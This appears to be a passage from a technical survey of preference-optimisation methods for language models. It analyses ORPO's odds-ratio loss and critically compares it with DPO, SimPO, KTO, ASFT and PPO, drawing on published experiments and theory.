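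They drew 50,000 pairs of numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculated the log of both ratios for each pair. The log odds ratios were more spread out. (The exact standard deviations for such draws are 2.6 for the log odds ratio and 1.4 for the log probability ratio.) The odds ratio is still the milder one to train with, because the loss falls as the log ratio grows and odds exaggerate any given difference in probability, so a smaller difference is enough to reach the same loss. If the chosen response's probability stays at 0.5 and training continues until the log ratio reaches 2, where the loss is 0.13, the rejected response's probability has to fall to 0.07 with the probability ratio but only to 0.12 with the odds ratio.

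But the difference nearly vanishes at lower probabilities. If the chosen response is at 0.1, the rejected response stops at 0.0135 with the probability ratio and 0.0148 with the odds ratio. The average token probability was only about 0.1 in the OPT-350M experiment that motivated the method. The odds ratio is also milder partly because of scale. Multiplying the log probability ratio by 2, as one could with DPO's $\beta$, would let the rejected response stop at 0.18 in the first example, which is milder than the odds ratio.

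Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, make the connection precise. They prove that, whenever the chosen response is ahead,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}}\le-\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{1-P_l}\big(\log P_w-\log P_l\big)\right)$$

and that the two sides are close when the gap is small. For 0.5 and 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.52 and the true penalty is 0.51. So the odds-ratio term behaves much like a length-normalised DPO loss without a reference model, in which $\beta$ is different for each pair. This $\beta$ is 1.1 when the rejected response has an average of 0.1, and 5 when it has an average of 0.8. What the odds contribute beyond a fixed $\beta$ is extra weight on pairs whose rejected response is still very likely. SimPO, which came out two months after ORPO, kept the length normalisation and used a fixed $\beta$ without the odds.

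Hong and colleagues also compared the two ratios directly by training on UltraFeedback with each, keeping the other settings the same. The probability ratio quickly drove the rejected responses' average log-probability below −4, a probability of less than 0.02 per token, while the odds ratio did so only after the model had begun to overfit. This supports their claim for those settings. But the test doesn't separate the effect of the odds' shape from that of their larger scale, and they report only the probabilities, not whether the responses were any better.

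### The weight on the penalty

Hong and colleagues trained Mistral, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback with three values of $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | log-probability rises | does not fall, and stays close to the chosen |
| 0.5 | rises | falls |
| 1.0 | falls | falls further |

The bottom row shows the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues studied in DPO, occurring here despite the SFT term. Displacement does not always occur at this weight. When Hong and colleagues trained OPT-350M on HH-RLHF with $\lambda=1$, the rejected responses became less likely, and the likelihood of the chosen ones rose about as much as under SFT alone.

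ORPO was meant to stop rejected responses from becoming more likely along with the chosen ones, but in the top row, where $\lambda=0.1$, the likelihoods of the two remain close on average. Hong and colleagues nevertheless used this value for their highest-scoring models. The penalty may still matter, since it can reorder some pairs without changing the average much, but those models' scores are weak evidence that rejected responses have to become less likely.

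Hong and colleagues also compared $\lambda=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$ on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10. With the larger weight, the model did worse in mathematics, reasoning and information extraction, but better in role play, the humanities and science. They suggest that a wide margin makes the model adapt too closely to the chosen responses in the training set, which helps with open-ended questions but hurts where there is one right answer. They do not recommend a single value.

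### What the missing reference model saves

To calculate the loss, DPO runs both responses in a pair through the policy and the reference model, which takes four forward passes. ORPO has no reference model, so it needs only two. Both methods also need two backward passes through the policy to calculate the gradients, and a backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward one. On that estimate, each pair takes 8 units of computation with DPO and 6 with ORPO, a saving of a quarter. *SimPO* (2024) reports a similar saving for another method without a reference model, which took about 20% less run time than a standard version of DPO and used about 10% less memory per graphics processor (GPU).

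Hong and colleagues measured a much larger difference. One pass through UltraFeedback with Mistral on two A100 GPUs took 12.6 hours with DPO and 5.5 hours with ORPO. ORPO didn't have to store a second 7-billion-parameter model, so it could process four pairs at a time on each GPU, while DPO could process one. These larger batches probably explain much of the gap. The benefit would be smaller on hardware with memory to spare.

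Developers can also remove the reference model from DPO's training run by calculating its probabilities beforehand and storing them, because they never change for a fixed dataset. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for preference and other late-stage training, did this for its 70-billion-parameter model. It saved more memory by processing the chosen and rejected responses separately. The reference model must still process the dataset once, but not again in every epoch (a complete pass through the training set).

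ORPO also avoids a separate SFT stage, which the 12.6 hours do not include. But total training time also depends on the number of epochs, so a faster epoch does not guarantee a shorter training run. In the smaller experiments, Hong and colleagues ran ORPO for ten epochs, and DPO for three after one epoch of SFT, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

### Experiments with small models

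The most controlled experiments used OPT models with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Hong and colleagues trained each on HH-RLHF and, separately, on UltraFeedback. They compared ORPO with SFT on the chosen responses, with SFT followed by DPO, and with SFT followed by PPO. All the models then answered the test prompts, and a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters picked the better of two answers. The figures are the percentages of comparisons that ORPO won, averaged over three rounds:

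| Dataset and model | Against SFT | Against DPO | Against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 125M | 84.0 | 41.7 | 66.1 |
| HH-RLHF, 350M | 82.7 | 49.4 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF, 1.3B | 78.0 | 70.9 | 65.9 |
| UltraFeedback, 125M | 73.2 | 48.8 | 71.4 |
| UltraFeedback, 350M | 80.5 | 50.5 | 85.8 |
| UltraFeedback, 1.3B | 69.4 | 57.8 | 65.7 |

ORPO's clearest advantage was over SFT, which it beat at least 69% of the time at every size and on both datasets. Including the rejected responses therefore helped, at least as measured by this reward model. ORPO lost to DPO at the smallest size, roughly tied with it at the middle size and beat it at the largest. Hong and colleagues read this as a trend with size. But the comparison covers only three small models, and DPO used the same $\beta$ of 0.1 in every run, so the pattern could partly reflect how well that value suited each model.

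The comparison with PPO is weak evidence about reward-model pipelines in general. PPO optimised its policies against a reward model with only 350 million parameters, and a different reward model scored them, so over-optimisation against the first could have lowered PPO's scores. Hong and colleagues attribute PPO's poor results to this mismatch and to PPO's instability. The scoring model had also learned from the same preference data that ORPO trained on. A fairer test would have given PPO a stronger reward model and used human judges or an unrelated evaluator.

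### Leaderboard results from 2024

For larger models, Hong and colleagues used AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed opponent. The opponent is an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, in the first version and GPT-4 in the second. These were the win rates in early 2024:

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | SFT, then DPO | 50.63% | 0.78% |
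| Phi-2 (2.7B) | ORPO | 71.80% | 6.35% |
| Llama-2 Chat (7B) | reward-model pipeline | 71.34% | 4.96% |
| Llama-2 Chat (13B) | reward-model pipeline | 81.09% | 7.70% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | ORPO | 81.26% | 9.44% |
| Zephyr-β (Mistral 7B) | SFT, then DPO | 90.60% | 10.99% |
| Mistral-ORPO-α (7B) | ORPO | 87.92% | 11.33% |
| Mistral-ORPO-β (7B) | ORPO on cleaned data | 91.41% | 12.20% |

The best-known result is that Mistral-ORPO-β beat Zephyr-β by 12.20% to 10.99%, a small lead given that each figure has an error of about one point. Zephyr-β's developers used 200,000 conversations for SFT before running DPO on UltraFeedback, while Mistral-ORPO-β was trained only on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback with about 61,000 pairs. When trained on the original version, the ORPO model scored 11.33%, barely ahead of Zephyr-β, and was behind it on AlpacaEval 1. Mistral-ORPO-β and Zephyr-β were level on MT-Bench,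 at 7.32 and 7.33, and each narrowly won two of four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. The better argument for ORPO is that it achieved about the same quality with much less data, though the comparison does not separate the effect of the loss from that of the cleaning.

Llama-2 Chat differs from the ORPO version in its data as well as its algorithm. Hong and colleagues also tried training Llama-2 with SFT and DPO, using the recipe from their other experiments, but the outputs were too poor to evaluate. They count this in favour of ORPO, which learned from the same limited data. It could equally mean that their baseline settings were bad. The Phi-2 baseline raises a similar doubt, since SFT alone won only 0.11% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.

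These scores stopped being records long ago. Zhao and colleagues reported 47.9% on AlpacaEval 2 in the same year for an 8-billion-parameter model, and ORPO scored well below DPO when they retested it under matched conditions.

Hong and colleagues also measured how varied the answers were. They sampled five answers to each of 160 prompts, converted them into vectors with another model, and calculated the average similarity. For Phi-2, ORPO gave less varied answers to the same prompt than DPO, with a similarity of 0.89 against 0.80. Across different prompts, ORPO's answers were less alike, at 0.52 against 0.60 for DPO, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign that its answers were more specific to the instruction. The Llama-2 results show the same pattern, but the DPO-trained Llama-2 used for comparison was the model whose outputs had been too poor to evaluate.

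## Controlled tests of ORPO against other direct methods

Hong and colleagues' results did not show how much of ORPO's success came from its loss and how much from its data and settings. Two later studies each trained ORPO and other direct methods on the same data with the same software. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method separately and tested instruction following, summarisation and mathematics. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared more variants on grade-school mathematics, with little tuning.

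### SimPO, KTO and ASFT

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) compares the average log-probabilities of the two responses and sets a target margin $\gamma$ for the chosen one's lead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log P_w-\beta\log P_l-\gamma\big)$$

As in ORPO, $P$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. With $P_w=0.5$, $P_l=0.4$, $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the lead is 0.45. The policy ranks the pair correctly, but the loss is still 1.01 because the lead is below the target, $\gamma$. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* that the target is the same for clear and doubtful preferences.

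Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs no pairs, because it learns from single responses marked good or bad:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\begin{cases}1-\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)-z\big)&\text{if }y\text{ is good}\\[2pt]1-\sigma\big(z-\hat r(x,y)\big)&\text{if }y\text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

Here $\hat r$ is DPO's implicit reward and $z$ is an estimate of the average $\hat r$ over the policy's own responses. Developers can also weight good and bad responses differently.

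Aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) uses the same odds as ORPO but scores each response separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT}}=-\log P_w+\lambda\big[-\log\sigma(\log\mathrm{odds}_w)-\log\sigma(-\log\mathrm{odds}_l)\big]$$

### The SFT term inside the odds ratio

The logistic function turns log odds back into a probability, so $\sigma(\log\mathrm{odds}_w)=P_w$ and $\sigma(-\log\mathrm{odds}_l)=1-P_l$. The bracket in the ASFT loss is therefore $-\log P_w-\log(1-P_l)$. The first term is the SFT loss again, and the second penalises a high probability for the rejected response.

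Gorbatovski and colleagues expand ORPO's odds-ratio term in the same way. Since $\sigma(\log\frac{a}{b})=\frac{a}{a+b}$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}}=-\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_w}{\mathrm{odds}_w+\mathrm{odds}_l}=-\log\frac{P_w(1-P_l)}{P_w(1-P_l)+P_l(1-P_w)}$$

Splitting the logarithm gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}}=-\log P_w-\log(1-P_l)+\log\big[P_w(1-P_l)+P_l(1-P_w)\big]$$

The first two terms are the bracketed expression in ASFT's loss. The sum in the last term never exceeds 1, so its logarithm is never positive and ORPO's loss is never larger than ASFT's. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the three terms are 0.69, 0.51 and −0.69, and they add up to 0.51, as before.

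Because $-\log P_w$ appears in the expansion, Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected that ORPO's separate SFT term was redundant. They proposed doing SFT first and then training on the odds-ratio term alone.

The algebra is right, but it supports the proposal only weakly, because the last term also depends on $P_w$ and partly cancels the first. In the example, the odds-ratio term pushes up $\log P_w$ with a strength of 0.8, compared with 1 for an SFT term. If the rejected response's probability falls to 0.05, the strength drops to 0.1, whereas ASFT's bracket keeps pushing with a strength of 1 whatever that probability is. ORPO's odds-ratio term therefore pushes the model strongly towards the chosen response only while the rejected one is still likely by comparison. Whether a developer can drop the SFT term needs to be tested experimentally.

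### ORPO in two stages

The first experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, only on data from UltraFeedback. For SFT, the researchers used the chosen responses from the same preference pairs, so the two-stage runs had no extra text to learn from. They tried several learning rates for each method. For one-stage ORPO, they also tried four values of $\lambda$ and either one or two epochs.

GPT-4 judged the models' answers on two benchmarks. Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 adjusts the win rate to correct for the judge's bias toward long answers. ArenaHard uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

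| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| One-stage ORPO, as published | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| SFT, then ORPO including its SFT term | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| SFT, then the odds-ratio term alone | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

One-stage ORPO did much worse than DPO. Two-stage ORPO tied with DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with the length correction, but DPO led by 20.0% to 17.8% without it. Each AlpacaEval 2 figure has an error of about 0.8 points. DPO also scored higher than two-stage ORPO on ArenaHard, though the confidence intervals overlap.

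The third row shows that adding an SFT stage did not improve on the one-stage score when the researchers kept ORPO's SFT term in the second stage. The score improved only when they also removed that term. The one-stage results also favored giving the SFT term less relative weight. The best $\lambda$ was 1, the highest value they tried, and removing the SFT term is the limit of making $\lambda$ very large. Hong and colleagues had used 0.1 for their leaderboard models, a value at which the SFT term dominates.

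Gorbatovski and colleagues then added a parameter that the published ORPO lacks:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\beta}_{\mathrm{OR}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_w}{\mathrm{odds}_l}\right)$$

The parameter $\beta$ is called a temperature. Unlike $\lambda$, which multiplies the whole term, it controls how quickly a pair's weight in the gradient falls as the odds ratio grows. At an odds ratio of 19, that weight (before the overall factor of $\beta$) is 0.05 when $\beta=1$ and 0.19 when $\beta=0.5$. With a lower $\beta$, training therefore continues to separate the responses in pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. There is no reference model here, so $\beta$ does not set the strength of a KL penalty.

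Tuning $\beta$ instead of leaving it at 1 raised the 8-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 points for ASFT. On a summarisation task with a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 7 points for ORPO and 43 points for ASFT. Any comparison that tunes $\beta$ for DPO but fixes it at 1 for ORPO puts ORPO at a disadvantage.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

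With these changes, Gorbatovski and colleagues could compare eight methods under one procedure. They ran SFT on UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 conversations, then trained on UltraFeedback with at least six values of $\beta$ for each method and, in most cases, several learning rates. These are the best results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Type of loss | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | ArenaHard |
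|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 26.82% | 19.0% |
| IPO | pairwise | 28.18% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | pairwise | 27.65% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 28.25% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 23.15% | 17.3% |
| NCA | pointwise | 23.21% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 23.19% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 20.82% | 13.5% |

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. A pointwise loss has one term that favors a high score for the chosen response and another that favors a low score for the rejected one. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO are pointwise variants of DPO, though Cal-DPO also has a pairwise term.

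ORPO and ASFT make the cleanest comparison because both score responses by their log odds, and ORPO did better by more than 7 points. The choice of score made less difference, since DPO, which measures probabilities against a reference model, and ORPO, which uses odds, were within 2 points of each other on both benchmarks.

The same pattern appeared with Mistral 7B and with Qwen 2.5 14B on six mathematics benchmarks, where answers can be checked without a judge. On those benchmarks, DPO and ORPO both averaged 32.8%, SimPO 31.5%, and the pointwise methods in the table about 31%. The two groups were close with the 7B Qwen model and with a 3B Llama model. For the Llama model, all eight methods had win rates between 10% and 12% on UltraFeedback, and all but ASFT had win rates above 90% on summarisation.

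Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the gap by pointing to the average score that a model gives the responses to a prompt. Suppose the log odds of the chosen and rejected responses are 3 and 1. Lowering both by 2, to 1 and −1, leaves ORPO's loss at 0.13 but cuts the bracketed term in ASFT's loss from 1.36 to 0.63. ASFT therefore trains the model to adjust both the order of the scores for each prompt and their overall level, while ORPO does not directly train the level.

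They hypothesize that adjusting these levels uses up some of the model's capacity. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity to both adjust levels and rank pairs. On a very hard task, it has too little to do much of either, so the methods perform similarly in both cases. On tasks in between, a pointwise loss uses some capacity to adjust levels, while a pairwise loss would use that capacity to rank difficult pairs.

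An experiment with tiny networks tested the idea. Each network received one number for the prompt and one for the quality of a response. For half of the prompts, the quality of both responses was raised by the same amount, which left their ranking unchanged. With three hidden units, networks trained on pairwise losses ranked the responses more accurately than those trained on the other losses. With one unit the results overlapped, and with more than four the difference disappeared. Without the added shift, all the losses did equally well at every size. In the trained 8-billion-parameter models, the prompt accounted for more of the variation in scores under pairwise losses, but the results for the smaller model were mixed.

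This supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't establish it for language models. The researchers have no separate measure of difficulty to predict where the gap should appear, and they leave testing the theory's predictive power to future work. The insensitivity to levels also makes likelihood displacement possible, a drawback their benchmarks may not capture.

A permutation test checked whether the grouping was a coincidence. There are 70 ways to pick four methods out of eight, and the test counts how many of these groups beat the remaining four by at least as much as the pairwise group did. For the 8-billion-parameter model, only the pairwise group itself met this standard on each of the four measures, giving $p=1/70=0.014$, the lowest value the test can produce. Any result in which all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones gives the same value, whether they win by 5 points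 or by 0.1. The four measures also score the same eight models, so their results are not independent. For the 3-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, two measures reached 0.014 with gaps of about 1.5 points, and the other two gave 0.057 and 0.44.

### Twenty losses on school mathematics

Li wrote software that implements 51 training algorithms, though the published comparisons cover fewer. In the largest experiment, Li trained a Qwen 2.5 Instruct model of 1.5 billion parameters with DPO and 19 other losses from the same family, using five random seeds for each loss. The task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. Li created preference pairs by self-play, using the model's own attempts at the training problems.

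ORPO had the highest average of the 20, at 53.9% correct against 49.8% for DPO, but the difference was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Tested alone, it gives $p=0.013$, below the usual threshold of 0.05. However, Li made 19 comparisons with DPO. If none of the losses truly differed and the tests were independent, there would be a 62% chance of at least one result below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse, at 38.2%.

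Li concludes that developers can safely use ordinary DPO. The data do not show that ORPO is better, but they are only weak evidence that it is no better. Li says that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, yet ORPO's lead of 2.5 standard deviations did not pass the corrected threshold. By a standard power calculation, a true difference of that size would pass less than half the time.

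Li also discovered that the software had not passed the random seed to the routine that orders the data. For 12 of the 20 losses, the final training loss was identical in all five runs. Yet the reported accuracies vary for every method, which is hard to reconcile with identical training. After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each, but not ORPO.

In those reruns, SFT scored 54.4%, about the same as ORPO in the original experiment. ORPO's loss includes an SFT term and DPO's does not, so imitation could explain all of ORPO's lead, and the rejected responses may have added nothing.

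SimPO's results show how much can depend on scale and settings. It was the worst of the offline methods at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but the best at 7 billion:

| Model size | Before training | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 26.1% |
| 1.5B | 31.2% | 54.4% | 49.1% | 38.7% |
| 3B | 10.7% | 18.4% | 14.4% | 6.9% |
| 7B | 75.8% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 85.8% |

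Formatting accounts for part of this result. At 3 billion parameters, the untrained model scored 10.7% under the strict rule for extracting answers and 62.9% under a lenient one. At 7 billion, SimPO's answers followed the expected format especially well. Li trained only small add-on matrices at that size, but the same technique made little difference at 3 billion, so it probably does not explain the reversal.

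The settings for SimPO were also unusual. Li used $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, so reaching the target would require the chosen response's average token probability to be about 150 times the rejected one's. Gorbatovski and colleagues cite a recommended ratio of $\gamma$ to $\beta$ of 0.5, which requires a factor of only 1.6. With Li's values, a pair's weight in the gradient barely depends on how well the policy ranks the pair, falling only from 0.62 to 0.60 as the chosen response's lead in average log-probability grows from 0 to 1. Rafailov and colleagues had found that DPO without such a weight could make a model degenerate. These values cannot be the whole explanation, because SimPO came first with them at 7 billion parameters, but its poor results in the smaller models are weak evidence of how a tuned version would perform.

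These experiments also provide little evidence about human preferences. No person compared two answers, and every problem has one correct result, so the data don't include differences of taste, trade-offs between helpfulness and safety, or the disagreement found among Ouyang and colleagues' labellers. The experiments measure how well each loss turns a correctness signal into correct, properly formatted answers. The differences between methods did not carry over to harder problems. Five of Li's methods were up to 19 points apart on GSM8K, but all five scored between 26.5% and 27.0% on MATH, a set of competition questions.

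### Whether ORPO and SimPO are the same objective

Li's ORPO and SimPO models were almost 16 points apart, but *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) classes the two objectives as algebraically equivalent. Gaikwad's algorithm, Opal, represents a preference loss as a score for each response, a weight for each prompt and a function applied to the margin, then reduces this representation to a standard form. Among 33 methods, ORPO and SimPO share one form, while DPO and nine other methods share a different one.

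Gaikwad calls two methods equivalent if they rank responses in the same order, so that their margins always have the same sign. ORPO and SimPO meet this condition if one ignores ORPO's SFT term and SimPO's target. ORPO's odds rise whenever $P$ rises, so both methods rank responses by average token probability. DPO ranks them by how far their probabilities have moved from the reference model's.

But having the same order does not make one loss a rewritten version of the other. For example, if one pair has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and another has 0.25 and 0.2, the log of the probability ratio is 0.22 for both, so SimPO treats them identically. ORPO's margins are 0.41 and 0.29. No function of SimPO's margin can produce both values, whatever the choice of $\beta$. Gaikwad's proof has a gap where it moves from margins with the same sign to margins with the same value. Gaikwad works through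 the equivalence of DPO and another method in detail, but not that of ORPO and SimPO.

Even a true equivalence of this kind would not guarantee that two methods train alike. Gaikwad acknowledges that equivalent objectives can have different gradients, converge at different speeds and end with different parameters. These differences matter especially for preference data with one label per pair, where training stops before either loss reaches a minimum, so the final model depends on the path training took, which the equivalence does not cover.

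The tuned results of Gorbatovski and colleagues are better evidence that the methods are similar in practice. At 8 billion parameters, ORPO scored within a point of SimPO on both benchmarks once it had a separate SFT stage and its own $\beta$. This version of ORPO also had no SFT term in its loss, and Gaikwad's comparison leaves out the same term.

### What ORPO offers over DPO

The tests give no reason to expect better answers from ORPO than from DPO. ORPO achieved the highest length-controlled score in Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison, 28.25%, but this depended on finding the right settings. Its three best configurations averaged 25.7%, against 26.2% for DPO's, and their scores varied about three times as much. Across all the settings searched, methods with a reference model were generally less likely to deteriorate when $\beta$ and the learning rate were badly matched.

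Results also depend on the starting model. Sun and colleagues had each model write five responses to every prompt, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst as the preference pair. A reward model can thus still supply the labels even when the loss does not need one. These are their length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | Before preference training | KTO | ORPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
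| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 28.2% | 34.9% | 32.0% | 46.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.3% | 18.9% | 24.0% | 22.5% |

DPO led by almost 15 points on one model and scored slightly below ORPO on the other. *From Baselines to Preferences* (Arcan, 2026) likewise reports large differences between DPO, ORPO and KTO in models trained to classify signs of anxiety and depression in interviews. Rebalancing the classes in the training data was decisive for only some of these methods.

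ORPO takes less compute to train, but in the matched test its published one-stage form scored almost 9 points below DPO on AlpacaEval 2. The SFT stage it avoids can also be small. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that with 5–10% of UltraChat, or roughly 10,000 to 20,000 conversations, each method reached at least 95% of the score it achieved with the full set.

When ORPO follows a separate SFT stage, its remaining advantage over DPO is that it doesn't need a reference model. DPO can get much of the same benefit if the developer calculates the reference probabilities in advance, and it is the safer choice for anyone who can do this. If even one pass through a reference model is inconvenient, SFT followed by the odds-ratio term can match DPO's quality, but the developer will probably have to search harder for good settings.

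## Direct methods against a reward model with reinforcement learning

Most of the comparisons so far have been between direct methods. ORPO's wins over PPO were an exception, but PPO used only a small reward model in those comparisons. In larger studies from 2024, carefully tuned PPO usually beat DPO, by about a point on broad benchmarks and by much more in programming. In theory, either method can do better, depending on which model is too small and how much data there is.

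### When one of the models is too small

DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes. If it can, and if the reward model can represent the true reward and preference data are unlimited, DPO and the reward-model pipeline produce the same policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analyze what happens when the policy or the reward model is too limited to meet these conditions. They measure a policy by its value, which is its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

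Their main example has three possible responses. A and B are good, with a true reward of 1 each, and C is bad, with a reward of 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The policy represents C as a point halfway between A and B, so C's probability always equals the geometric mean of the other two. It can make C less likely only by favouring one good response over the other.

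People choose A and B equally often when they compare the two, so those pairs favour equal probabilities. Comparisons of A with C push the policy towards A as strongly as comparisons of B with C push it towards B. DPO's loss is lowest when all three responses are equally likely, which gives a value of 0.667. Reinforcement learning with the true reward does better, because a policy that answers A nearly every time has a KL penalty of only 0.11 and a value of 0.89.

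If the reward model has the limitation instead, C's reward must be the average of A's and B's. The best fit to the preferences is then three equal rewards, and reinforcement learning on equal rewards leaves the policy where it started. DPO with an unrestricted policy finds the true optimum. These are the values for each combination:

| Policy | Reward model | Reward-model pipeline | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
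| unrestricted | unrestricted | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| limited | unrestricted | 0.890 | 0.667 |
| unrestricted | limited | 0.667 | 0.959 |
| limited | limited in the same way | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| limited | can output only one set of scores | 0.729 | 0.667 |

Shi and colleagues give the figures in the bottom row, and the others follow from the same formulas. The pipeline does better in that row partly by luck. Its reward model can only output scores of 0.1 for A, −0.1 for B and 0 for C. These scores wrongly rank B below C and fit the preference data worse than DPO's three equal implicit rewards do. But they shift the policy towards A, with probabilities of 67%, 9% and 24%, which happens to improve it. Shi and colleagues conclude that the method with the better reward produces the better policy, but in this example a better reward cannot mean one that is closer to the preferences.

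They also construct a case in which a more flexible reward model makes the pipeline perform worse than DPO. The difference is about five millionths, so the case shows only that this can happen.

Experiments with GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, matched the predicted order. Shi and colleagues treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers and used the true reward, reinforcement learning beat online DPO, which trains on newly sampled responses. When they trained the whole policy but used a reward model with most of its layers frozen, online DPO performed better.

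### When preference data are scarce

Even two networks of the same size don't have equally hard jobs. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy chooses one token at a time, so its probabilities have to reflect how well the response is likely to turn out from each point. For a token that isn't the last, the optimal policy depends on

$$q=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]$$

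where the average runs over the ways in which the reference model might continue. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and a token can lead to a response with a reward of 1 or to one with a reward of 0. If the reference model picks the good continuation half the time, $q$ is 0.72. If it does so a tenth of the time, $q$ is 0.25. The rewards are the same in both cases, but the policy has to learn a different number.

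Shi and colleagues show that DPO can need more preference data than learning a reward model first. In their task, a response has two tokens and $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the part of the reward that is hard to learn. With $n$ preference pairs, a reward learner that exploits this sparsity can achieve a squared error of order $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, $k\log d$ is about 345, so DPO's error would be roughly three times as large, ignoring constants. A proportion of 5% is plausible, since Shi and colleagues cite work in which a fine-tuned reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features.

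The learner with the low error has to search through subsets of features, which quickly becomes impractical. The lower limit for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and in this range the theorem proves an advantage only for that impractical learner. A practical learner has a guaranteed error of the order of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. With 1,000 features and a million pairs, this guarantee is 0.019, while DPO's rate is 0.001. The practical learner may do better than its guarantee.

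### Dialogue and programming in 2024

The widest gaps in practice come from Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. They used Llama 2 for dialogue and Code Llama for two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContests. Besides ordinary DPO, they tried an iterative version in which a model writes new responses, a reward model or a set of program tests labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. These are the main results, with 7-billion-parameter models for dialogue and 34-billion-parameter models for code:

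| Task and measure | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness relative to a released model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems | 38.6% | not tried | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems | 3.9% | not tried | 3.7% | 9.1% |
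| CodeContests | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 judged PPO's response better than DPO's in 42% of comparisons, worse in 30%, and tied in the rest. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 28%.

The helpfulness result on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, is less clear than it looks. Xu and colleagues labelled the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. DPO's scores in the table match those of a run trained without the pairs in which both responses were safe, the only pairs whose labels reflected helpfulness. A run that kept those pairs scored +2.46 for helpfulness, above the PPO model in the table, but only 80.8% of its responses were safe. PPO still did best overall, scoring +4.47 for helpfulness with 99.6% safe responses when trained from the same starting model.

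On programming tasks, PPO needed no reward model because a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. DPO trained on the correct and incorrect solutions supplied with CodeContests and produced meaningless code. It scored zero, which suggests that the run broke down, so the result is poor evidence of DPO's limits. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory APPS problems, slightly fewer than the 30.0% solved with SFT.

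Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness to responses outside the data. They prove that every policy the reward-model pipeline can produce also minimises the DPO loss, but that DPO has other solutions the pipeline can't produce. For example, if the reference model never writes C and the only pair prefers A to B, any policy that never writes B minimises the DPO loss, including one that writes C 90% of the time. The pipeline can't produce that policy because the KL penalty for writing C would be infinite.

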